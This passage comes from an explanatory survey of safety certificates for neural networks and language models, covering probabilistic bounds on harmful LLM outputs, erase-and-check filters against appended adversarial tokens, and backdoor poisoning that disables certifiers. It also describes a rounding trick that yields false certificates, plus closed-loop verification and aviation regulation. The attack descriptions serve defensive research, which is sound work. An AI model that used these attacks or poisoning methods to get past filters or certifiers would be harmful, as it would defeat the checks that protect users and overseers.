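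Each prompt took about two minutes. By running 32 at a time, Wadhwa and colleagues finished all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes on one H100 GPU, or two for the Llama model. A comparison method that sampled complete responses and added up their probabilities was also sound but much less efficient. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the model runs.

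The witness for a risky verdict is a list of failing responses whose probabilities add up to more than 10%. For a safe verdict, it is a list of passing responses whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. Anyone with the model's weights can check either list by recomputing the probabilities and repeating the test, without searching for the responses again.

The main limitation is response length, because the number of likely responses grows quickly as they get longer. The responses had at most 32 tokens, or 16 in a third task about leaked email addresses. The results also apply only to the exact prompt. Adding a comma changes the probabilities and requires a new search, so BEAVER does not establish robustness to small changes. Finally, they hold only if the system samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, and many systems adjust them.

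Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, which makes their output too long for this method. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled the chains and bounded only the answer that followed each one. They tested two reasoning models on the code task. Among the chains whose draft code passed the security test, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, so reading only the chain would have missed these failures.

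### Responses too rare to sample

A harmful response may be so unlikely that ordinary sampling never produces it. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound on the probability of harmful responses to a fixed prompt. They search the tree of possible responses, favouring probable branches that look likely to turn harmful. To recognise these, they average the model's internal activations separately over 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses, take the difference as a "harmful" direction, and look for branches whose activations point that way.

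The direction only guides the search. If the direction is poor, the search finds fewer harmful responses and the bound is weaker, but the bound is still sound because it counts only responses that the search found and the test labelled harmful.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and a response counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and ordinary sampling settings, random sampling found no harmful response, so its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to about 5%. The guided search proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. If ten million people sent this prompt, at least four on average would get a harmful response. For Phi-4 and a similar question, the bound was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Each experiment covered several settings and took about an hour on one H100 GPU.

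The word test is crude, since it also counts a refusal that mentions one of the chemicals. A lower bound on harm can't show that a prompt is safe, because the harmful responses the search missed might be much more common than those it found. Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with their own implementation of this method, giving both the same budget per prompt. Their implementation identified fewer risky prompts than BEAVER and no safe ones.

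### Checking a simplified model

Another approach replaces the language model with something easier to analyse. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the most likely tokens at each step, for example enough to cover 90% of the probability but no more than three, and combine all the others into a single "rest" state. A standard model checker, which analyses systems with a finite number of states, then calculates exactly how often the kept texts have a property such as gender bias.

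The result is exact for the kept texts, but they may be a small part of what the model can write. If the kept tokens cover 90% of the probability at every step, the kept texts cover 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% after ten tokens, so a result of zero bias leaves up to 65% unexamined. BEAVER also drops unlikely tokens to save memory, but it counts their probability as undecided, so its intervals remain valid for the full model.

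Agarwal and colleagues propose to approximate a transformer by a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states for which verification algorithms exist. They also give a statistical test of whether a model's outputs are close to those of some automaton, which needs only samples, not the model's weights. Their construction starts from a one-layer transformer and requires a table with a row for every text up to some length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a length of two gives ten billion rows, so applying the construction directly to a real language model is impractical.

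### From one prompt to many

A developer can't run BEAVER on every prompt users might send, but a random sample supports a statistical guarantee. For each task, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts from a large set that paired each request with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts. They used the number of risky prompts in the sample to calculate a lower confidence bound on the share of risky prompts in the whole set.

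With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email task are risky for each of the five models. A model fails this task if it outputs any of 3,294 real addresses from the Enron email archive. On code, Llama-3.3-70B has the highest lower bound, at 46%, and every model's bound is at least 27%. On toxicity, the lower bounds are 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and between 83% and 90% for the other three.

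As in randomized smoothing, the error rate is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound too high. The guarantee applies to prompts drawn at random from this set. It doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve with a carefully chosen prompt, or describe ordinary users, whose prompts are different. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish such figures in a model card, a document describing the model's properties, so that others with access to the weights can recompute them. They also cite statistical certificates for other properties, including bias, risks in long conversations and how AI agents choose tools.

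### Certified input filters

The last kind of guarantee concerns a filter in front of the model. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi mention erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues published in 2024. Erase-and-check protects against attackers who add tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognises it as harmful. The method runs the filter on the full prompt, then on versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to a fixed number. If the filter flags any version, the system rejects the prompt.

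Suppose the filter recognises a harmful request when it appears alone, and an attacker appends up to 20 tokens. One of the shortened versions is then the original request, so the filter flags it whichever tokens the attacker chose. This worst-case guarantee holds for a language model of any size because it doesn't depend on the language model.

The guarantee covers only harmful requests that the filter already recognises, and it doesn't limit what the model writes in response to prompts that pass. The system may also reject more harmless prompts, because a shortened version of a harmless prompt may look harmful. Protecting against 20 tokens added at the end takes 21 runs of the filter, but protecting against tokens inserted anywhere in the text takes many more. For example, removing every possible set of three tokens from a 50-token prompt gives 19,600 versions to check.

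A filter can also have its own certificate, and safeNLP suggests using small verified classifiers to screen inputs before they reach a larger model. But Wadhwa and colleagues point out that filters offer no protection once a model's weights are public, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters.

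## Judging what a certificate supports

A certificate can be mathematically correct and still not support the decision someone wants to base on it. An assessor, such as a regulator or a customer's safety engineer, can find out what it supports by asking seven questions. The table applies them to Murray's certificates for an MNIST network.

| Question | What the assessor needs to know | Murray's MNIST result |
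|---|---|---|
| Which network? | The exact weights and preprocessing in use | A fully connected ReLU network with 98.40% test accuracy |
| Which region? | Its shape, size and centre | All inputs within an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 of a test image |
| Which property? | Whether the decision is constant, or also correct | Constant; comparing it with the label is a separate step |
| Which method, and what error rate? | Whether the result is a proof or a statistical statement | A Lipschitz bound, with no sampling error |
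| Which arithmetic? | The number format and rounding rules | Single precision, rounding to nearest |
| Who checked it? | Which parts a proof assistant or an outsider confirmed | Rocq checked the theory, but not the certifier's code |
| What share of real inputs does it cover? | How many inputs get a certificate, and where they come from | 95.50% of the 10,000 MNIST test images |

The strongest claim these answers justify is that, for 9,550 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, this network, running in single precision with standard rounding, gives the same answer on every input within an ℓ2 distance of 0.3, provided that the certifier's code is correct. On 9,517 of those images, the answer also matches the label. The certifier reached no conclusion about the remaining 450 test images.

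The proviso is there because nobody has formally verified the code. Murray tested the part of the code that assumes exact arithmetic against the formally verified certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, and the two gave identical results on three networks.

A dishonest supplier could exploit rounding to obtain false certificates. To show how, Murray added a million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled the addition in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the altered network still had 98.33% accuracy. The older certifier, which assumes exact arithmetic, certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced counterexamples for 370 images, 7.9% of those certified. Murray's own certifier certified no images for the altered networks.

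### From test images to new inputs

Certificates for test images can support a statement about average performance on new ones. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove that if an attacker can move every input by up to ε, the network's expected accuracy is at least its expected certified accuracy at ε. This holds because an input that is both certified and correctly classified stays correctly classified wherever the attacker moves it. The proof assumes that the true label doesn't change within ε.

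Expected certified accuracy is an average over all inputs the network might receive, so a test set only gives an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. With n independent test inputs and a chance of error α, the true value is at least the measured one minus

√(ln(1/α) / 2n).

Murray's network has a measured certified accuracy of 95.17% on n = 10,000 test images. With 95% confidence, its true certified accuracy is therefore at least 93.9%. This holds only if new images come from the same source as the test images, and if the developer didn't use the test images to choose the network or its settings.

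No one can tell from the average whether a particular new image is safe. The certificates cover only images within 0.3 of a test image, and a newly written digit will almost never be that close, since changing one pixel from white to black moves an image by 1.

### Certifying each input as it arrives

The alternative is to run the certifier on every input the deployed system receives. If certification succeeds, the system returns the network's answer; otherwise it abstains. Suppose an attacker changed the original image by at most ε and the system certifies the altered image at radius ε. The original lies within ε of the altered image, so the network gives both the same answer. This guarantee does not require access to the original.

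A certified answer can still be wrong. The small network with margin h₁ − h₂ − 0.75 outputs B at (0.3, 0.3), where the correct class is A. Since the boundary is 0.075 away in the ℓ∞ norm, a check at radius 0.05 succeeds and the system returns B with a valid certificate. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require access to the true answer at run time, and that no current method comes close to doing this.

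Murray's results show what such a check would do on four test sets. The figures below follow from the published certified rates and accuracies and allow fully for rounding.

| Dataset | Abstains | Answers correctly | Answers wrongly | Wrong without the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.5% | 95.2% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 17.8% | 78.5% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.1% | 17.0% | 1.9% | 42.3% |
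| HIGGS | 23.2% | 59.1% | 17.6% | 28.1% |

The check removes many wrong answers, because they often have small margins. But on HIGGS, the particle-physics dataset, nearly a quarter of the certified answers are wrong. On CIFAR-10 the system would abstain on four images out of five.

Run-time certification also has to be fast. Murray's check took 2 to 6 milliseconds per input on these networks, after a one-off calculation that took seconds to minutes. Mangal and colleagues consider Lipschitz certificates well suited to run-time use, but think smoothing, constraint solving and linear relaxations require too much computation.

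When the system abstains, a fallback has to take over. A mail server can hold a suspicious message for a person to read, but a car's obstacle detector can't wait for one. An attacker may also cause abstentions deliberately. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, trained networks to become uncertifiable when a secret pattern appears in the input. Adding 1% of poisoned examples to the training data reduced the certified share by up to 95 percentage points. The pattern is absent from the test set, so an evaluation before deployment looks normal. At run time the certifier's certificates remain sound, but it abstains on most of the marked inputs, and the fallback has to handle them. The defences Lorenz and colleagues tried had little or no effect.

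A larger certified radius offers some protection against refusals caused by small changes to the input. If the certifier computes the radius by dividing the margin by a fixed Lipschitz constant, moving an input by ε reduces its radius by at most ε. An input certified at 2ε is therefore still certified at ε after the move, so certified accuracy at 2ε is a lower bound on the share of test inputs that the system answers correctly under any attack of size ε.

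### From one decision to a whole system

A controller can make an acceptable decision at every step and still cause an accident. Suppose a verifier proves that a car's network brakes fully whenever an obstacle is less than 10 metres away. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, stopping takes 40 metres. If the network doesn't brake until the obstacle is 10 metres away, the car crashes even though the network satisfies the claim at every step.

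Closed-loop verification analyses the controller together with equations for the system it controls, called the plant. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states. It bounds the network's outputs over that set, computes every state the plant could reach before the next control decision, and repeats these steps from the new set. The system is safe for the period covered if none of these sets contains a dangerous state.

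Errors can grow quickly in this loop. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. Interval arithmetic bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5, and the next state between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the computed range extends to about 58 in each direction. But x + u equals 0.5x, so the true range shrinks to about 0.001 in each direction. Tools avoid much of this error by tracking how the controller's output depends on the state. CROWN-Reach does this by combining CROWN's linear bounds with polynomial approximations of the plant.

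*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 such problems. Each controller has fewer than a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers. The table shows some of the results, with computing times.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
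| Same task, trained on sets of states | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds its altitude | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft respects a speed limit for 40 s | unknown | no result reported | unknown |

Training makes a large difference to verification, as it does with image classifiers. CORA verified the robot controller trained on sets of states about 180 times as fast as the one trained in the ordinary way. For the spacecraft, simulations looked stable, but the set CORA computed grew too large to be useful.

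CORA's "verified" result for balancing a pole on a cart covers an initial region whose sides are only 40% of the specified length. On a simple pendulum, three tools proved that the controller meets its specification, while the fourth, immrax, found a violation. The three proofs apply to a network that updates its output every 0.05 seconds, and the violation applies to one that responds continuously, so both answers can be correct.

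The results for the aircraft benchmark, VerticalCAS, cover only part of its specification. An aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending. Every second, one of nine networks, selected by the previous advisory, issues a new advisory to the pilot. The specification requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten seconds, whichever permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed only two strategies, always choosing the middle of the permitted accelerations and always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. At an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, both tools proved that the aircraft meets the separation requirement under both strategies. At 22.5 feet per second, they proved it only for the middle acceleration, and at 25.5 and 28.5 they refuted it for both.

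These refutations don't show that the networks gave bad advice. From 129 feet, even the strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark leaves a separation of only 99.5 feet after two seconds if the initial descent is 25.5 feet per second, and 93.5 feet if it is 28.5 feet per second. No network could have met the requirement from either state. Better advice might have prevented only the refutation at 22.5 feet per second. The violations are also not near-collisions, because the two aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

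### Safety certificates for controllers

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed period, but a barrier function can give a guarantee with no time limit. It assigns a number to every state, and the proof shows that this number starts at or above zero, cannot fall below zero while the controller is running, and is below zero in every dangerous state.

For the car, let d be the distance to the obstacle in metres and v the speed in metres per second, and take

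B = d − v²/10.

The second term is the stopping distance. Under full braking it shrinks exactly as fast as d does, so B stays constant. If the network brakes fully whenever B reaches zero, B can never become negative. The distance is then always at least v²/10, and the car doesn't hit the obstacle. The verifier has to prove that the network brakes fully in every state where B is zero, which is a claim about a region of inputs. (A network that acts only every tenth of a second needs to start braking slightly earlier.)

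For systems without such a simple formula, researchers train a second network, called a neural safety certificate, to serve as the barrier function. A verifier then checks the conditions over the whole state space of interest. If they hold, the system is safe regardless of how the certificate was found. Stability proofs work similarly, with a function that must keep decreasing until the system settles. The guarantee still depends on the plant's equations, so worn brakes or a wet road can invalidate it.

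### What official texts ask for

In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a report on using formal methods to gain approval for machine learning. It demonstrates the methods on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, for use in ground maintenance. According to EASA, formal methods can provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of its main certification objectives. The report recommends no particular tool and concludes that the methods need to scale better. The demonstration replaced general requirements with local ones around test points, so it has the same limitation on new inputs.

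EASA's later concept paper, Issue 02, sets out which work a developer must repeat after a change. If an approved model moves to new hardware, the developer must meet the implementation objectives again, but EASA expects no change to the training objectives. If the model gets a new function, nearly all the objectives apply again. An assessor can treat certificates similarly, since new hardware may change the arithmetic and a new function usually changes the region and property to be certified.

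Binding rules for aviation are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It plans a second proposal in 2026 to connect these specifications to existing aviation law, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", including robustness testing and performance monitoring. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guideline yet specifies which tools or methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

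The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is a guide to assessing neural networks with formal methods. It divides the properties to assess into four kinds: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. A robustness certificate is evidence of stability, a Lipschitz bound is evidence of limited sensitivity, and closed-loop analysis is evidence of reachability. Relevance concerns how much each input contributes to the result. The standard leaves the choice of region and required score to its users.

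Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but it doesn't require a mathematical proof or specify a perturbation radius. A certificate can therefore support a claim of compliance but can't establish compliance alone. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it. For aviation, the requirements take effect through EASA's rules.

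### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs that cover an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. The robot benchmark is a tiny example. Its equations of motion are the world model, the obstacle and the goal are the specification, and CORA is the verifier.

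They start from the premise that tests cannot rule out rare or hidden failures, a limitation that matters more as systems become more capable. They also expect AI to help people write the models and proofs, which would otherwise take too much work.

Andrew Dickson (2024) accepts in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification works for software, but argues that a proof concerns symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate. According to Dickson, the threats that worry people most, such as engineered pathogens, depend on biology and human behaviour that nobody can model in enough detail, and nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson doubts that AI will solve these problems in time, since an AI able to do so would probably arrive along with the threats.

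The best defense of the proposal is that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow a range of values for uncertain quantities, as an input region does, and the proof then holds for every value in that range. Developers can also restrict a system to a narrow task and switch to a simple backup controller when observations contradict the model. The critics' best answer is that a model broad enough to guarantee that it includes reality may allow so many outcomes that no useful system can be verified. And a backup helps only if the monitor detects the problem before the harm is done.

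Work on certificates supports the premise about testing, because researchers have trained networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks fail to find. This work shows that a small checker can confirm an untrusted verifier's result, at least for small networks. There is also some evidence that AI can help with proofs. Murray developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, then audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements, because Rocq cannot check whether those are the right ones.

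The evidence on scale is less favourable. Closed-loop tools handle controllers with fewer than a thousand neurons, and no method comes close to a full proof about a large language model's behaviour. Defenders of certification can answer that it may be enough to verify each proposed action, or a small controller that can overrule the large model. Checking individual decisions at run time can be much easier than proving a claim about all of them, but such a system may often have to abstain.

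The evidence is mixed on specification, Dickson's central concern. Even for handwritten digits, researchers chose radii that included images on which people no longer agreed with the certified answer. But one inequality is enough to specify a safe distance from another car, and three tools each took about three seconds or less to prove that a neural controller keeps it. The benchmarks involve simple motion and a few measured quantities, so they provide no evidence on whether anyone can specify or model harm from a pathogen.
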